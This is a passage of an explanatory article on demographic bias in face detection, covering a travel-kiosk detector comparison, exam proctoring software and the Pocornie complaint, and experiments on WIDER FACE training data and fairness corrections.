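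Lowering the threshold of the last stage can't recover a face that an earlier stage rejected. To raise recall past a certain point, Viola and Jones had to remove whole stages, which let more false alarms through.

### Three detectors on the same photos

System B's failures could have come from its camera, its instructions, its quality check or its detector. To isolate the detector, Cook and colleagues ran three free detectors on 622 photos from System A, which had worked for almost everyone. They also ran them on enrolment photos of the 624 volunteers, taken before the kiosk test under conditions suitable for an identity document. They left out System B's photos because many darker-skinned people would have been missing from them. The same kind of filtering can distort a face test set.

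The first detector was OpenCV's Haar cascade for frontal faces. The second came from Dlib, another free library, and used histograms of oriented gradients. A gradient is the direction and strength of the change in brightness at a pixel. The detector divides a window into small square cells and measures how much of the change in each cell runs in each direction. For a face, these numbers form a coarse map of its edges, such as the line of the brow or the side of the jaw. The detector multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results, and reports a face if the total is high enough.

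Davis King, who wrote Dlib, described how he trained its face detector in a reply to *reproducing dlib frontal face detector training*. The detector combines five sets of weights: one for faces seen from the front, one for each side, and two for frontal faces tilted to the left or right. All use a window of 80 by 80 pixels. The frontal set was trained on 4,748 images from Labeled Faces in the Wild and found 90% of the faces in those same images. The Viola-Jones detector, a Haar cascade, had already found a face in each of these images.

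The third detector was a single-stage neural network, which also runs inside OpenCV.

For all three, a box counted as a hit if it contained both eyes, the nose and the mouth. Two reviewers checked the boxes and agreed on every one. The table gives the miss rates.

| Photos | OpenCV cascade | Dlib | Neural detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment (624) | 0.32% | 0% | 0% |
| System A (622) | 8.36% | 4.02% | 0% |

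On System A's photos, the cascade missed 52 people and Dlib missed 25. Cook and colleagues fitted the same kind of regression to these misses. The next table compares the results with System B's. Each row changes one factor and holds the others at their average, with no glasses or head covering unless stated. A dash means the selection dropped the factor.

| Predicted failure or miss rate | System B | OpenCV cascade | Dlib |
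|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest skin | 0.45% | 0.28% | 0.32% |
| Darkest skin | 8.03% | 24.34% | 5.91% |
| Average volunteer | 1.43% | 1.79% | 1.03% |
| With glasses | 9.04% | 11.88% | – |
| With a head covering | 8.89% | 7.27% | 7.94% |
| Youngest | 0.53% | – | – |
| Oldest | 4.40% | – | – |
| Shortest | – | – | 0.02% |
| Tallest | – | – | 22.80% |

The cascade's overall miss rate was close to System B's failure rate, and skin lightness, glasses and head coverings predicted both. This is good evidence that the detector caused much of System B's failures. The match isn't complete, because the experiment left out System B's eye cascade and quality check. Age predicted failures on System B but not misses by the cascade, so the age effect may have come from one of those parts.

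The paper's abstract gives a range of 0.28% to 24.34%. Those figures come from running the cascade on another kiosk's photos, and neither kiosk failed that often in the test. The 24.34% has a standard error of 8 points, so the plausible range is very roughly 12% to 43%. For System B's 8.03%, the range is about 3% to 20%. These two ranges overlap, so it's unclear whether the cascade really did worse on System A's photos than System B did on its own photos.

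Height mattered only for Dlib, which missed taller people more often. Cook and colleagues don't explain why. A tall person's head may have been partly out of frame, or the camera may have photographed it from below, and Dlib has no set of weights for faces seen from below. The 22.80% is the least certain number in the table because it applies to someone more than three standard deviations taller than average and comes from a model fitted to data with only 25 misses.

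### Does low facial contrast explain it?

The regressions show that darker-skinned people were more likely to go undetected, but not why. Cook and colleagues suggest in passing that skin lightness probably matters because of how it interacts with the camera's optics, but they did not measure exposure or contrast in the photos.

The way a Haar cascade works makes facial contrast a plausible proxy feature. *Facial Contrast Is a Cross-Cultural Cue for Perceiving Age*, a study of how people judge age, defines the contrast of a feature such as the eyes as:

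contrast = (skin brightness − feature brightness) ÷ (skin brightness + feature brightness)

*Aspects of Facial Contrast Decrease with Age* found that the eyes, lips and brows were darker than the surrounding skin in every face measured. A cascade can therefore use this contrast to find most faces. But eyes and brows are already dark, so the darker the surrounding skin, the smaller the difference in brightness can be. If the photo is also underexposed, the difference may be too small for the face to pass an early stage.

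Viola and Jones anticipated part of this problem. Their detector divides the brightness values in each window by their standard deviation, so a dim face and a well-lit one give similar feature values. This works well if the window contains only a face, but less well if it also contains something bright.

Suppose the eyes fill 20% of a window and skin fills the rest. On a lighter face, the eyes have a brightness of 60 and the skin 140. On a darker face, the values are 30 and 70. The difference between skin and eyes is 80 on the lighter face and 40 on the darker one, but after the correction it is 2.5 standard deviations on both. Now suppose a wall with a brightness of 200 replaces some of the skin and fills 10% of each window. The corrected difference falls to 2.0 on the lighter face and 0.9 on the darker one, because the wall contrasts more with the darker face and accounts for most of the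 variation in that window.

The values in this example are invented, and the paper doesn't report how bright the backgrounds were, but the example shows how a detector that never measures skin colour could still miss darker-skinned people more often. A similar mechanism might explain the effect of glasses, since reflections can brighten the eye region and frames can cover part of it. Dlib's method corrects for brightness within small areas of the image, so a bright wall at the edge of the window should affect it less. This is consistent with skin lightness affecting Dlib less, though the two detectors differ in many other ways.

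Uneven training data is another possible cause. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition systems based on older methods show high levels of bias*, a news report on the study, states that the older detectors appear to have learned mainly from lighter-skinned people. The study did not examine training data. Viola and Jones used 4,916 faces from a random web crawl and did not count them by skin tone, and OpenCV's cascade may have been trained on a different set. The two explanations are compatible, because a cascade trained on few low-contrast faces could end up with cut-offs too high to detect them.

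One way to test the contrast explanation is to measure contrast in each of System A's photos and add it to the regression. If low contrast causes the misses, the coefficient for skin lightness should shrink towards zero.

The neural detector found every face in the same photos, so the images contained enough information to detect everyone.

### Why earlier tests could have missed the problem

The cascade missed 2 people in the enrolment photos and 52 in System A's photos. A developer who tested it only on photos like the enrolment ones would have seen a miss rate of 0.32% and no meaningful gap between groups.

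For the enrolment photos, volunteers faced the camera in front of a grey background with a neutral expression, and a member of staff checked the result. The volunteers also took off any glasses and head coverings, so some of the increase from 0.32% to 8.36% came from what people were wearing. The regression suggests this was not the only cause, because it predicts a miss rate of 1.79% in System A's photos for an average person without glasses or a head covering.

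Cook and colleagues also point out that an early test may have had too few darker-skinned users. System B's predicted failure rate was below 1% for people with the lightest skin, so a test with mostly light-skinned users would have shown a low average failure rate even in realistic conditions.

Whichever of these happened, the companies developing such kiosks had little reason to look closely at face detection. Most research on demographic differences in face recognition is about the matching step, and Cook and colleagues observe that customers rarely ask how well a product detects faces. Yet in earlier scenario tests, failure to acquire was consistently the largest source of error in systems that process many people quickly.

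A kiosk can ask people to take off their glasses, but it is harder to ask them to remove a head covering worn for religious reasons, and they can't change their skin colour or age. Improving the photo would be one remedy, since the cascade worked well under enrolment conditions. But those conditions require a plain background and a member of staff, and a fast, automatic kiosk is meant to work without either.

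### Replacing the cascade

The simpler remedy is to change the detector. The neural detector missed nobody in either set of photos, and developers who already use OpenCV can switch to it without adding another library. Cook and colleagues recommend that libraries deprecate an older method (mark it as outdated and steer developers away from it) if a better one is about as easy to use. They acknowledge that neural detectors can need more computing power, and that the data used to train them can raise copyright and privacy problems.

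John Howard, one of the researchers, wrote on LinkedIn, "Please don't use OpenCV in publicly facing applications that deal with faces," according to Biometric Update. Taken literally, that advice is broader than the evidence supports, because the detector that missed nobody also runs in OpenCV.

OpenCV has since removed the cascade from its main library in version 5, which *OpenCV 5 Is Here* (Gola and Singh, 2026) announced in June 2026. The new documentation page *Object Detection (xobjdetect module)* lists it among the extra modules that developers install separately. OpenCV (2025) had presented the plan as part of a general clean-up of its code and recommended deep-learning detectors instead. Nothing indicates that the kiosk study prompted the change. Products already running an older version are unaffected, and some exam software has used similar detectors.

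The neural detector missed nobody in 622 photos, but all the photos came from one site, where cooperative people stood one at a time on a marked spot. Zero misses in 622 photos is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.5%. The uncertainty is larger for darker-skinned people. The darkest band in System B's results seems to have contained 62 people (11 failures among 62 gives the 17.7%), and zero misses among that many is compatible with a miss rate of nearly 5%. That rate would still be a large improvement on the cascade, but it could leave a gap between groups that this test was too small to detect. The paper also doesn't report false alarms, so it's unclear whether the neural detector would produce more of them in a busy hall.

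Other neural detectors don't necessarily do as well. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) used the detector SCRFD on a mixture of passport-style photos, security-camera stills and video. SCRFD found no face in 14.9% of the images, and adding a second detector reduced that to 3.4%. Another system in the study failed on 22% of the images with its default minimum face size and on 3.3% with a smaller one. Moussi and colleagues found that detectors they trained themselves still did notably worse on Black people's faces.

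Little is known about how the neural detector in the kiosk study was trained. In *Dataset used for training DNN Face Detector*, vikasguptaiisc (2018) asked on an OpenCV forum which images the detector's makers had used. One reply quoted a training note that mentions only a huge dataset available online and advises leaving out small, blurred or heavily hidden faces. A 2020 reply said that, according to the model's creator, the dataset was WIDER, a public collection of labelled photos. In *Training data / provenance of the res10 SSD face detector*, another user asked in 2026 for the source of the training data and any known differences in performance by skin tone. That question had no replies when *Any help with this Training data / provenance* listed it with a last activity date of July 10.

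## Exam proctoring software that could not see some students

Exam proctoring software runs on a student's own laptop, usually with nobody watching, so a missed face can keep the student out of an exam or count as a sign of cheating. At a travel kiosk, a member of staff checks the passport by hand if the machine can't find the traveller's face. Many universities adopted proctoring software in 2020, when the pandemic closed exam halls. Outsiders have since tested whether it misses darker-skinned students more often, and a student in the Netherlands took her university to a human rights body over the issue.

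### From a missed face to a suspicion

Proctorio (2021), one of the best-known sellers of exam software, described its product in a letter to six US senators who had asked about bias. Universities choose which features to switch on, and two of these features depend on the face detector. Before the exam, the software checks that the webcam shows a face. During the exam, it marks parts of the recording for the examiner to review. If it finds no face, it marks that the student may have left the room, and if it finds two, that someone else may have come in.

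After three failed attempts at the entry check, a chat window opens with a support agent, who can override the software. Proctorio put the average wait in 2020 at about 12 seconds. The face, webcam and lamp are the same on each attempt, so whatever caused the first failure is likely to cause the next. If each attempt had a 20% chance of failing, for example, more students would probably fail three in a row than the 0.8% expected if the failures were independent. The Christian Science Monitor's *Online exams raise concerns of racial bias in facial recognition* describes a law student, Areeb Khan, whose exam software reported "poor lighting". Adding light didn't help, and he also tried the bathroom, the brightest room in his apartment.

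Proctorio stressed in its letter that only the examiner decides whether a student cheated. The software still influences which recordings the examiner watches, because it can rank students for review using weights the examiner sets. A student whose face the detector keeps missing can move up that ranking.

A flag can be very weak evidence of cheating. The digital rights group EFF describes a California bar exam in which software from another company, ExamSoft, flagged over 3,000 people, more than a third of those taking it. Reviewers cleared 98% of them. Exam software raises flags for many reasons, so these figures don't measure how often it failed to detect a face.

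### Running the detector on public photos

In 2021 Lucy Satheesan, a student at a college that used Proctorio, examined the code of its browser extension. Motherboard's *Proctorio Is Using Racist Algorithms to Detect Faces* reported that the extension's face detection files had the same names as files from OpenCV, a free image-processing library. The extension's models also gave the same results as OpenCV's on the same faces, and a security researcher reproduced the analysis.

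Satheesan then ran the models on nearly 11,000 faces from FairFace, a public collection of photos labelled by race. The models failed to find faces in 57% of the images labelled as containing Black faces, compared with 41% for Middle Eastern faces, 40% for white, 37% for East Asian, 35% for Southeast Asian or Indian, and 33% for Latino.

When Motherboard asked Proctorio whether it used these models, a spokesperson sent a link to a page of software licences that included OpenCV's. The company didn't answer when asked whether it had fine-tuned them (trained them further for its own use). In a later blog post, *Setting the Record Straight*, Proctorio objected to the photos. FairFace includes children, cartoons, side views and people hiding their faces, and none of its images came from a webcam. Proctorio also quoted Satheesan and a co-author as calling the original work "a flawed blog post".

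The objection is a good explanation for the high overall miss rates. Few universities would keep paying for software that couldn't find 40% of their white students, so these photos must be much harder than a typical webcam image. It explains the 17-point gap in miss rate between Black and white faces less convincingly. Cartoons and side views could explain that gap only if they were more common among the photos labelled Black, and Proctorio gave no evidence that they were. In one photo, the models found a white woman's face but missed that of the Black woman next to her, who was in almost the same pose.

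Skin tone doesn't fully explain the results, though. The models missed white faces more often than Southeast Asian and Indian ones, perhaps partly because of the photos themselves.

A miss rate on single photos also can't be treated as a rate of failed logins, because a webcam supplies many images a second. A program that needs to find a face in only one of them will fail much less often than one that needs a face in most of them. Satheesan's figures cover the models but not the rules Proctorio applies to their output. Motherboard also didn't report which OpenCV models were tested, which matters because OpenCV's Haar cascade did far worse than its neural detector in the kiosk study.

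Proctorio says its outside auditors "found no measurable bias", and it makes their reports available to current and prospective customers. It refused to show the report to the Dutch broadcaster RTL Nieuws, which then ran its own test in October 2023. *RTL News* (2023), PONT Data&Privacy's summary of the investigation, reports that the detector worked significantly less well on Black faces, but gives no miss rates. Proctorio again objected that none of the images came from a webcam.

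Letting people test the software with their own webcams is one way to address that objection. Fight for the Future's *Ban Eproctoring* (2021) announced a public tool, built on the same software as Proctorio, that let anyone check whether the software detected their face. This tests real rooms and cameras, but people who already suspect a problem are the most likely to try it, so their results wouldn't give a reliable miss rate.

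### Flags in four university courses

In *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software*, Yoder-Himes, Asif and colleagues (2022) studied the reports that instructors at the University of Louisville received from a different product, Respondus Monitor. The reports covered 357 students in four large science and technology courses in autumn 2020, with one exam from each course. For each student, the report lists the flags, the share of the exam during which the software detected a face, and a priority score (low, medium or high) for how much the recording needs review.

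A researcher sorted the students into six skin tone categories using a photo from the start of the exam. A second researcher sorted 40 of the photos and chose the same category only 47% of the time, but was almost always within one category of the first. The team therefore merged the six categories into three. "Darker" here means only the two darkest of the original six, which is narrower than the usual Fitzpatrick grouping of types 4 to 6.

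| Average per student | Darker (41 students) | Medium (187) | Lighter (129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags of all kinds | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| "Missing from frame" flags | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Share of exam time flagged | 7.64% | 3.33% | 1.56% |
| Share of exam time with a face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |

Darker-skinned students were also significantly more likely to get a medium or high priority score. About four-fifths of the difference in flags between darker- and lighter-skinned students came from "missing from frame" flags, so most of the difference depended on whether the software found a face.

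These figures measure flags and detection time, which are not the same as misses, because students sometimes really do leave the frame:

time without a detected face = time out of view + time in view × miss rate

The software detected no face during 22% of the exam for darker-skinned students and 8% for lighter-skinned ones. If no student left the frame, those are the miss rates. If every student was out of view for 8% of the time, the miss rates are about 15% and zero. The gap is 14 percentage points in the first case and about 15 in the second, but both assume that the two groups spent equal time out of view.

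To check whether the groups behaved differently, Yoder-Himes and colleagues watched the recordings of the 298 students whose videos were still available. They found no significant difference in whether students left the frame, covered part of their face or appeared to cheat. But they didn't count how often students left the frame, so the groups could still have differed in time out of view. Only 12 students showed possible signs of cheating, none of them Black, and the software had given eight of the 12 a low priority score.

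Lighting differed slightly by skin tone. Students with darker and medium skin more often had light coming from behind or the side, while lighter-skinned students more often had it in front. Yoder-Himes and colleagues doubt that this explains the results, because lighting didn't differ by race and showed no relationship with flags across the whole sample. Yet Black students averaged 2.80 minutes of flagged time, against 0.85 for White students. Internet interruptions were slightly more common among darker-skinned students, but rare overall. The researchers examined these factors one at a time. A regression like the one in the kiosk study would have better estimated the gap between students with the same lighting and connection.

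Flags and priority scores did not differ significantly between men and women. The paper's abstract describes women with the darkest skin as far more likely to be flagged than darker-skinned men, but the evidence for that comparison is weak. The software detected a face 78% of the time for these women and 81% for these men, and the sample had only 24 of the women and 17 of the men. Most of the statistically significant differences were between darker-skinned women and students with lighter skin. With so few darker-skinned men, the study could easily have missed a real problem affecting them.

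The article includes no reply from Respondus. In its software, Respondus advises students to sit in a well-lit room and avoid light from behind. Some companies advise darker-skinned students to add extra lighting. Yoder-Himes and colleagues criticise this advice because it reminds those students, just before an exam, that the software treats skin tones differently.

The researchers didn't track whether flags led to accusations. A university report listed three cases in which staff had used the software's output to support an allegation of cheating, and none in which it was the main evidence. Instructors' accounts suggested they often relied on it informally.

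### Robin Pocornie's complaint

Robin Pocornie was a master's student in bioinformatics at VU Amsterdam and took exams with Proctorio in 2020–21. She said the software often failed to detect her, with messages such as "face not found" or "room too dark". It also cut her off from the questions several times during an exam, and she had to log in again. The university denied that this was discrimination. In July 2022, with help from the Racism and Technology Center, she took the case to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose rulings on discrimination are not binding.

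That December, the Institute issued an interim finding that shifted the burden of proof to the university. Its announcement, republished by PONT Data&Privacy as *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022), gives the reasons. Both sides agreed that the software had caused Pocornie trouble on some occasions, and academic research showed that face detectors generally work less well on darker-skinned people. She had no effective way to examine the software herself, and in similar cases the EU's Court of Justice has let people use more general data to support a presumption of discrimination. According to the Institute, nobody had previously shown algorithmic discrimination to be plausible in this way.

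VU's defence at this stage relied on Proctorio's denial, an outside study commissioned by Proctorio, and the university's own login records. The Institute gave the study little weight because it wasn't public. VU argued that the records showed no exceptional number of problems for Pocornie, but the Institute found that they didn't provide a proper comparison with other students. Cursor's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* reported that VU had not supplied the other students' average login time. The Institute gave the university ten weeks to produce better evidence.

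VU responded with a statistical report by one of its own professors. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom reviewed the report at the Racism and Technology Center's request and argued that it didn't prove the software was free of discrimination (Bits of Freedom, *Monthly update on human rights & tech*, 2023).

According to Proctorio's *Response to RTL Nieuws*, the records show that Pocornie got into 14 of her 15 exams within a minute and was delayed for two minutes on the other. The company says she blamed her glasses in a support chat during that delay and passed the check after adjusting or removing them.

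On October 17, 2023, the Institute ruled that VU had not discriminated by using the software. Ad Valvas, the university's independent newspaper, reported the reasons in *‘VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint’*. VU had shown that Pocornie's login problems had causes unrelated to her skin colour, including a poor internet connection and her glasses. The Institute also did not fault VU for failing to test the software beforehand, because the university had acted under pandemic pressure and relied on Proctorio's information. The ruling came before the EU's AI Act, which classes exam monitoring as high-risk.

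But the Institute did find discrimination in how VU handled the complaint, which VU had left for seven months. In *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), VU apologised and said it would review its complaints procedure and reconsider remote exams. Proctorio's founder, Mike Olsen, said in *Our Commitment to Our Principles* that the company ended its contract with VU because of how the complaint was handled.

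The ruling doesn't settle whether the software worked less well for darker-skinned people in general. As Bits of Freedom objected, the Institute considered only Pocornie's case and chose not to examine the broader question.

### Why one failed login proves so little

A difference in miss rates can show that a group has more failures than it should, but not which failures are the extra ones. If two groups are otherwise alike, the extra share is:

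extra share of the worse-served group's misses = 1 − (lower miss rate ÷ higher miss rate)

Satheesan found miss rates of 57% for Black faces and 40% for white faces, so about 30% of the misses of Black faces would not have happened at the white rate. The same calculation gives about 99% for the darkest skin compared with the lightest, using the miss rates that the kiosk study predicted for the Haar cascade. Neither figure comes from students at webcams, so general research of this kind could justify shifting the burden of proof without establishing why Pocornie's logins failed.

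The explanation involving glasses has a similar weakness. In the kiosk study's model, glasses caused far more problems for people with dark skin than for people with light skin. A darker-skinned person might fail with glasses on and pass without them, but would probably have passed with glasses on if their skin had been lighter. The kiosk study appeared after the ruling and tested a different system, but it shows why evidence about glasses doesn't exclude an effect of skin tone.

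One student's login records can't show whether the software fails more often for darker-skinned students either. Suppose the entry check fails 5% of the time for most students and 10% of the time for darker-skinned students. Over 15 exams, most students would average 0.75 failures and darker-skinned students 1.5. If failures are independent, about 17% of the students with the 5% rate would still have two or more. A darker-skinned student with two failures would therefore not look unusual, even though her risk of failure on each check was twice as high.

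The records also leave out some failures. Proctorio reasoned that Pocornie passed the check within two attempts in each of her other 14 exams, because those exams had no support chats attached. But Proctorio told the senators that a chat opens automatically only after three failed attempts, so a student who passed on the third attempt would have no chat on record. Entry times also don't cover the interruptions she reported during exams.

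A better test would compare failed logins and interruptions across many students of known skin tone, accounting for glasses, lighting and internet connection. VU and Proctorio held those records, but a university doesn't normally know its students' skin tones. The Louisville study classified skin tone from photos, with the students' consent.

Such a test also has to use the same version of the software as the student's exam. Proctorio told the senators that the consultancy BABL AI would audit version 2 of its face detector, and that it expected results by the end of the spring 2021 semester. Pocornie took her exams in that academic year, and an audit of version 2 would be poor evidence about any exam she took on version 1. Re-examining the original recordings would avoid this problem, but each university decides how long Proctorio keeps them. If a complaint waits seven months, as Pocornie's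 did, the recordings may be gone before anyone investigates.

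## WIDER FACE: what changing the training data does

To learn how training data affects a detector, researchers have to train several versions themselves, changing who appears in the images or how much each face counts in training, and score every version on the same test. The people who tested the travel kiosks and exam software from outside couldn't change the training data, but two teams have done so with WIDER FACE, a standard public dataset for face detection. When one team left a whole group out of training, recall for that group fell by at most three percentage points.

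### A benchmark without group labels

For *WIDER FACE*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2015) searched Google and Bing for photos of 60 kinds of event, such as parades and concerts. They deleted images without a face, removed near-duplicates, and had annotators draw a box around every recognisable face. The dataset has 393,703 faces in 32,203 images. Because people found the faces, it isn't limited to faces that an older detector had found, as Labeled Faces in the Wild is.

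WIDER FACE is also hard. Half of its faces are only 10 to 50 pixels tall, and none of the four detectors its makers tested in 2015 reached 30% AP on the hardest part. *Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022) calls WIDER FACE the de facto benchmark for overall performance. According to the 2020 forum reply, it may also have supplied the training data for the neural detector that missed nobody in the kiosk study.

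WIDER FACE's labels record whether a face is partly hidden and whether its pose is unusual, but not the person's sex, age, skin tone or ethnicity. A developer can therefore train and test a detector on the dataset without seeing whether it misses some groups more than others.

Yang, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Fairness in Face Detection in Computer Vision Systems*, added such labels while working at Amazon. Three paid annotators judged each face's sex, age band and skin tone, and the majority decided. To get more varied training faces, the team used a classifier to guess each face's group before choosing which ones to label, and soon stopped adding White men. The paper reports 25,000 labelled training faces, but *Amazon Alexa WiderFace Demographics*, Amazon Science's description of the released data, reports only about 9,000. A classifier trained on those faces then guessed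 the labels of the rest, bringing the total to about 150,000.

Moussi and colleagues objected that choosing faces with a classifier can carry the classifier's errors into the dataset. For WIDER-FAIR, one person labelled the perceived ethnicity and sex of every face by hand. About 71% of the faces were labelled White, and roughly a tenth each were labelled Asian, Black and Indian. The paper gives the size as 16,256 images, but this is probably the number of faces, because WIDER FACE publishes boxes for only about 16,100 images and the team discarded some of those.

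To check the labels, the team used a face recognition program to convert each face into a list of numbers, then tested whether faces with similar numbers had the same label. Most did, so the annotator was consistent. The check can't show whether a second annotator would have agreed.

The team also dropped any image containing a face that covered less than 0.15% of the picture. In a photo of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, that is a square about 39 pixels wide. WIDER-FAIR therefore leaves out many of the small, distant faces that make WIDER FACE difficult.

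### Training without one group

Moussi and colleagues trained YOLOv5, a single-stage detector, on sets from which they had removed all the Asian, all the Black or all the Indian faces. They kept the number of images the same in every training set, because having less data could by itself have lowered a detector's recall. They used the same test set throughout, which included every group, with a similar mix of easy and hard images for each.

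The table gives recall averaged over required IoUs from 0.5 to 0.65 and over three training runs. Disparity is the standard deviation of recall across the four groups.

| Left out of training | Recall, Asian | Recall, Black | Recall, Indian | Recall, White | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian faces | 92.0% | 85.7% | 91.5% | 89.5% | 2.5 points |
| Black faces | 91.1% | 83.5% | 92.0% | 90.0% | 3.3 points |
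| Indian faces | 90.8% | 86.5% | 92.0% | 89.4% | 2.1 points |

Recall for Black faces was 83.5% when the detector had trained without them, and 85.7% or 86.5% when it had trained without another group. That drop of 2.2 to 3.0 points is larger than the variation in recall for groups that stayed in the training data, which was at most 0.8 points depending on which other group was left out. This is only a rough check, because the paper gives no error margins.

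However, leaving Asian or Indian faces out of the training data didn't lower recall for the group left out. The detector found 92.0% of Asian faces after training on none, its best result for that group.

### What a group's share explains

Part of the gap in recall between Black and White faces comes from the training data. Including Black faces in training cut the gap by about half, from 6.5 points to 3.8 or 2.9 points.

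A group's share of the data doesn't explain the remaining differences in recall. White faces were the large majority, yet the detector found them less often than Asian or Indian faces. Black faces had about the same share as Asian and Indian faces, but their recall was 4 to 6 points lower.

One reason may be that a detector can learn to find one group's faces from those of other groups, since much of what makes a face recognisable is common to all of them. The remaining faces may have contained everything the detector needed to learn to find Asian faces, but only part of what it needed for Black faces. Removing one group at a time can't test this properly because another group may make up for the missing one, so removing two at once would be a better test.

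Removing White faces from the training data would be the most direct test of whether a group's share of that data matters. Moussi and colleagues didn't report such a test. It would have left only about 4,700 of the 16,256 faces, so every other training set would have had to shrink to the same size.

Moussi and colleagues suggest that the gap that persisted when Black faces were included may come from the learning process itself, because the test images were equally difficult for every group. But they describe filtering only for blur, small size and hidden faces. An underexposed face can be large, sharp and unobstructed and still have very little contrast for a detector to use, so some of the remaining gap could come from lighting.

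### A smaller gap that helps nobody

Moussi and colleagues repeated the experiment by sex.

| Left out of training | Recall, women | Recall, men | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 76.0% | 73.0% | 1.5 points |
| Women's faces | 74.5% | 73.1% | 0.7 points |
| Men's faces | 78.8% | 71.1% | 3.8 points |

These recall figures are about 15 points lower than those in the ethnicity experiment, and the paper doesn't explain why, so it's safer to compare numbers only within each table.

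Judged by disparity alone, the detector trained without any women's faces is the fairest. Its disparity was half that of the detector trained on everyone because its detection rate for women, the better-served group, was 1.5 points lower, while its rate for men was essentially the same.

This is levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term for reducing a disparity by making results worse for the better-served group when nothing requires it, and points out that the worse-served group gains nothing directly. A developer who compared many versions of a detector and kept the one with the lowest disparity could unknowingly pick one that levels down, even though nobody would propose removing women from a training set as a correction.

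A detector trained without any men's faces still found 71.1% of them, only slightly less than the 73.0% found by the detector trained on both sexes. Recall for women rose by 2.8 points, presumably because more of the training images showed women. Leaving women out did not produce a similar gain for men.

### Five corrections during training

Yang, Gupta and colleagues kept the training images and changed how the detector learned from them. They started from RetinaFace, a popular single-stage detector, in a small version suited to phones and a larger, more accurate one. Training normally reduces the sum of two losses:

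loss = box loss + face loss

The box loss grows when a predicted box is badly placed, and the face loss grows when the network is wrong about whether a box contains a face. The team tried three existing corrections and two of its own.

Reweighting multiplies the loss on each face by a number that depends on how common its group is:

weight = share of the rarest group ÷ share of this face's group

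A group here is a combination of sex, age band and skin tone. If the rarest group makes up 0.5% of the faces and the most common makes up 20%, each face in the rarest group gets a weight of 1 and each face in the most common gets 0.025. Every group then has the same total weight.

The next two corrections try to remove information about the group from the detector's features, which are the numbers the network computes from the image before it decides where the faces are. Both add a second small network that guesses a person's group from those features. The uniform confusion method penalises the features unless the guesses are evenly spread:

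confusion loss = average over boxes of [−(1 ÷ K) × Σ ln(probability guessed for group k)]

Here K is the number of groups. With two groups, a guess of 50% each gives a loss of 0.69, while a guess of 90% and 10% gives 1.20. Training therefore favours features from which the second network can't tell the groups apart.

Gradient reversal has the same aim but turns it into a contest. The second network trains to guess the group correctly, and the detector trains on

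loss = box loss + face loss − α × the second network's loss

so it gains whenever the guesses get worse. The constant α sets how much this matters compared with finding faces.

Yang, Gupta and colleagues point out a drawback of both methods. Glasses help a detector find a face, but they are more common among older people, so they also carry information about age. A detector that has to hide that information may stop using glasses.

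Their first new method, attribute-orthogonal detection, is milder. The part of the network that detects faces and the part that guesses groups each put weights on the same features, and training penalises the overlap between the two sets of weights:

overlap = |detector weights · group weights| ÷ (length of detector weights × length of group weights)

With two features, weights of (3, 4) for detecting faces and (4, 3) for guessing groups have an overlap of 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. Changing the group weights to (4, −3) reduces the overlap to zero. Both parts can still use both features if they combine them differently.

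Their other method, attribute-attended learning, uses the group instead of hiding it. The network predicts the group for each candidate box and uses that prediction to compute a multiplier for every feature, so different cues can carry more weight for different people. This resembles training a separate detector for each group, but without hard boundaries, which suits skin tone because many people fall between categories.

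### What the corrections achieved

The table gives the standard deviation of recall across groups, in percentage points. Recall is averaged over required IoUs from 0.5 to 0.95, so many loosely placed boxes count as misses.

| Correction | Small: sex | Small: age | Small: skin tone | Large: sex | Large: age | Large: skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.55 | 1.54 | 1.31 | 1.08 | 1.51 | 0.96 |
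| Reweighting | 1.54 | 1.69 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.46 | 0.85 |
| Uniform confusion | 1.39 | 1.55 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 1.23 | 0.88 |
| Gradient reversal | 1.49 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 1.56 | 0.91 |
| Orthogonal | 1.34 | 1.50 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.24 | 0.81 |
| Attended | 1.44 | 1.69 | 1.07 | 0.94 | 1.30 | 0.88 |

No method was best in every case. Reweighting, the simplest, reduced the skin tone disparity in the small detector by a quarter, more than any other method, but increased the age disparity. The age disparity was the hardest to reduce in the small detector, where the best method lowered it from 1.54 to 1.48.

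Yang, Gupta and colleagues rate the orthogonal method best for the small detector, with a 10% reduction averaged over sex, age and skin tone. They report a 5% reduction for uniform confusion, based on an average of 1.39, but its three figures average 1.32, the same as for the orthogonal method. For gradient reversal on the large detector, they report an average of 1.01 and a 15% reduction, but the three figures average 1.08, a reduction of about 9%.

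The researchers could have lowered the disparity simply by making the detector worse, so they kept only versions whose recall was within half a point of the original's. They made an exception for gradient reversal on the large detector, because even its best version lost 1.1 points of recall.

For sex, the published figures make it possible to work out who gained. With two groups, the standard deviation is half the gap, so

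recall, worse-served sex = average recall − standard deviation

recall, better-served sex = average recall + standard deviation

as long as the same sex did worse at every required IoU. The first row gives the original recall, and the others give the change in points.

| Correction | Small: worse-served sex | Small: better-served sex | Large: worse-served sex | Large: better-served sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
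| None | 64.08% | 67.18% | 70.24% | 72.40% |
| Reweighting | +0.08 | +0.06 | −0.06 | −0.20 |
| Uniform confusion | +0.20 | −0.12 | +0.45 | +0.23 |
| Gradient reversal | +0.39 | +0.27 | −0.98 | −1.62 |
| Orthogonal | +0.27 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.27 |
| Attended | −0.17 | −0.39 | −0.09 | −0.37 |

All ten corrected detectors had a smaller disparity between the sexes than the originals, but five of them found a smaller share of both men and women. Most of these losses are a few tenths of a point or less and could be due to chance. The clear exception is gradient reversal on the large detector, which had the lowest sex disparity of all but lowered recall for the worse-served sex by about a point.

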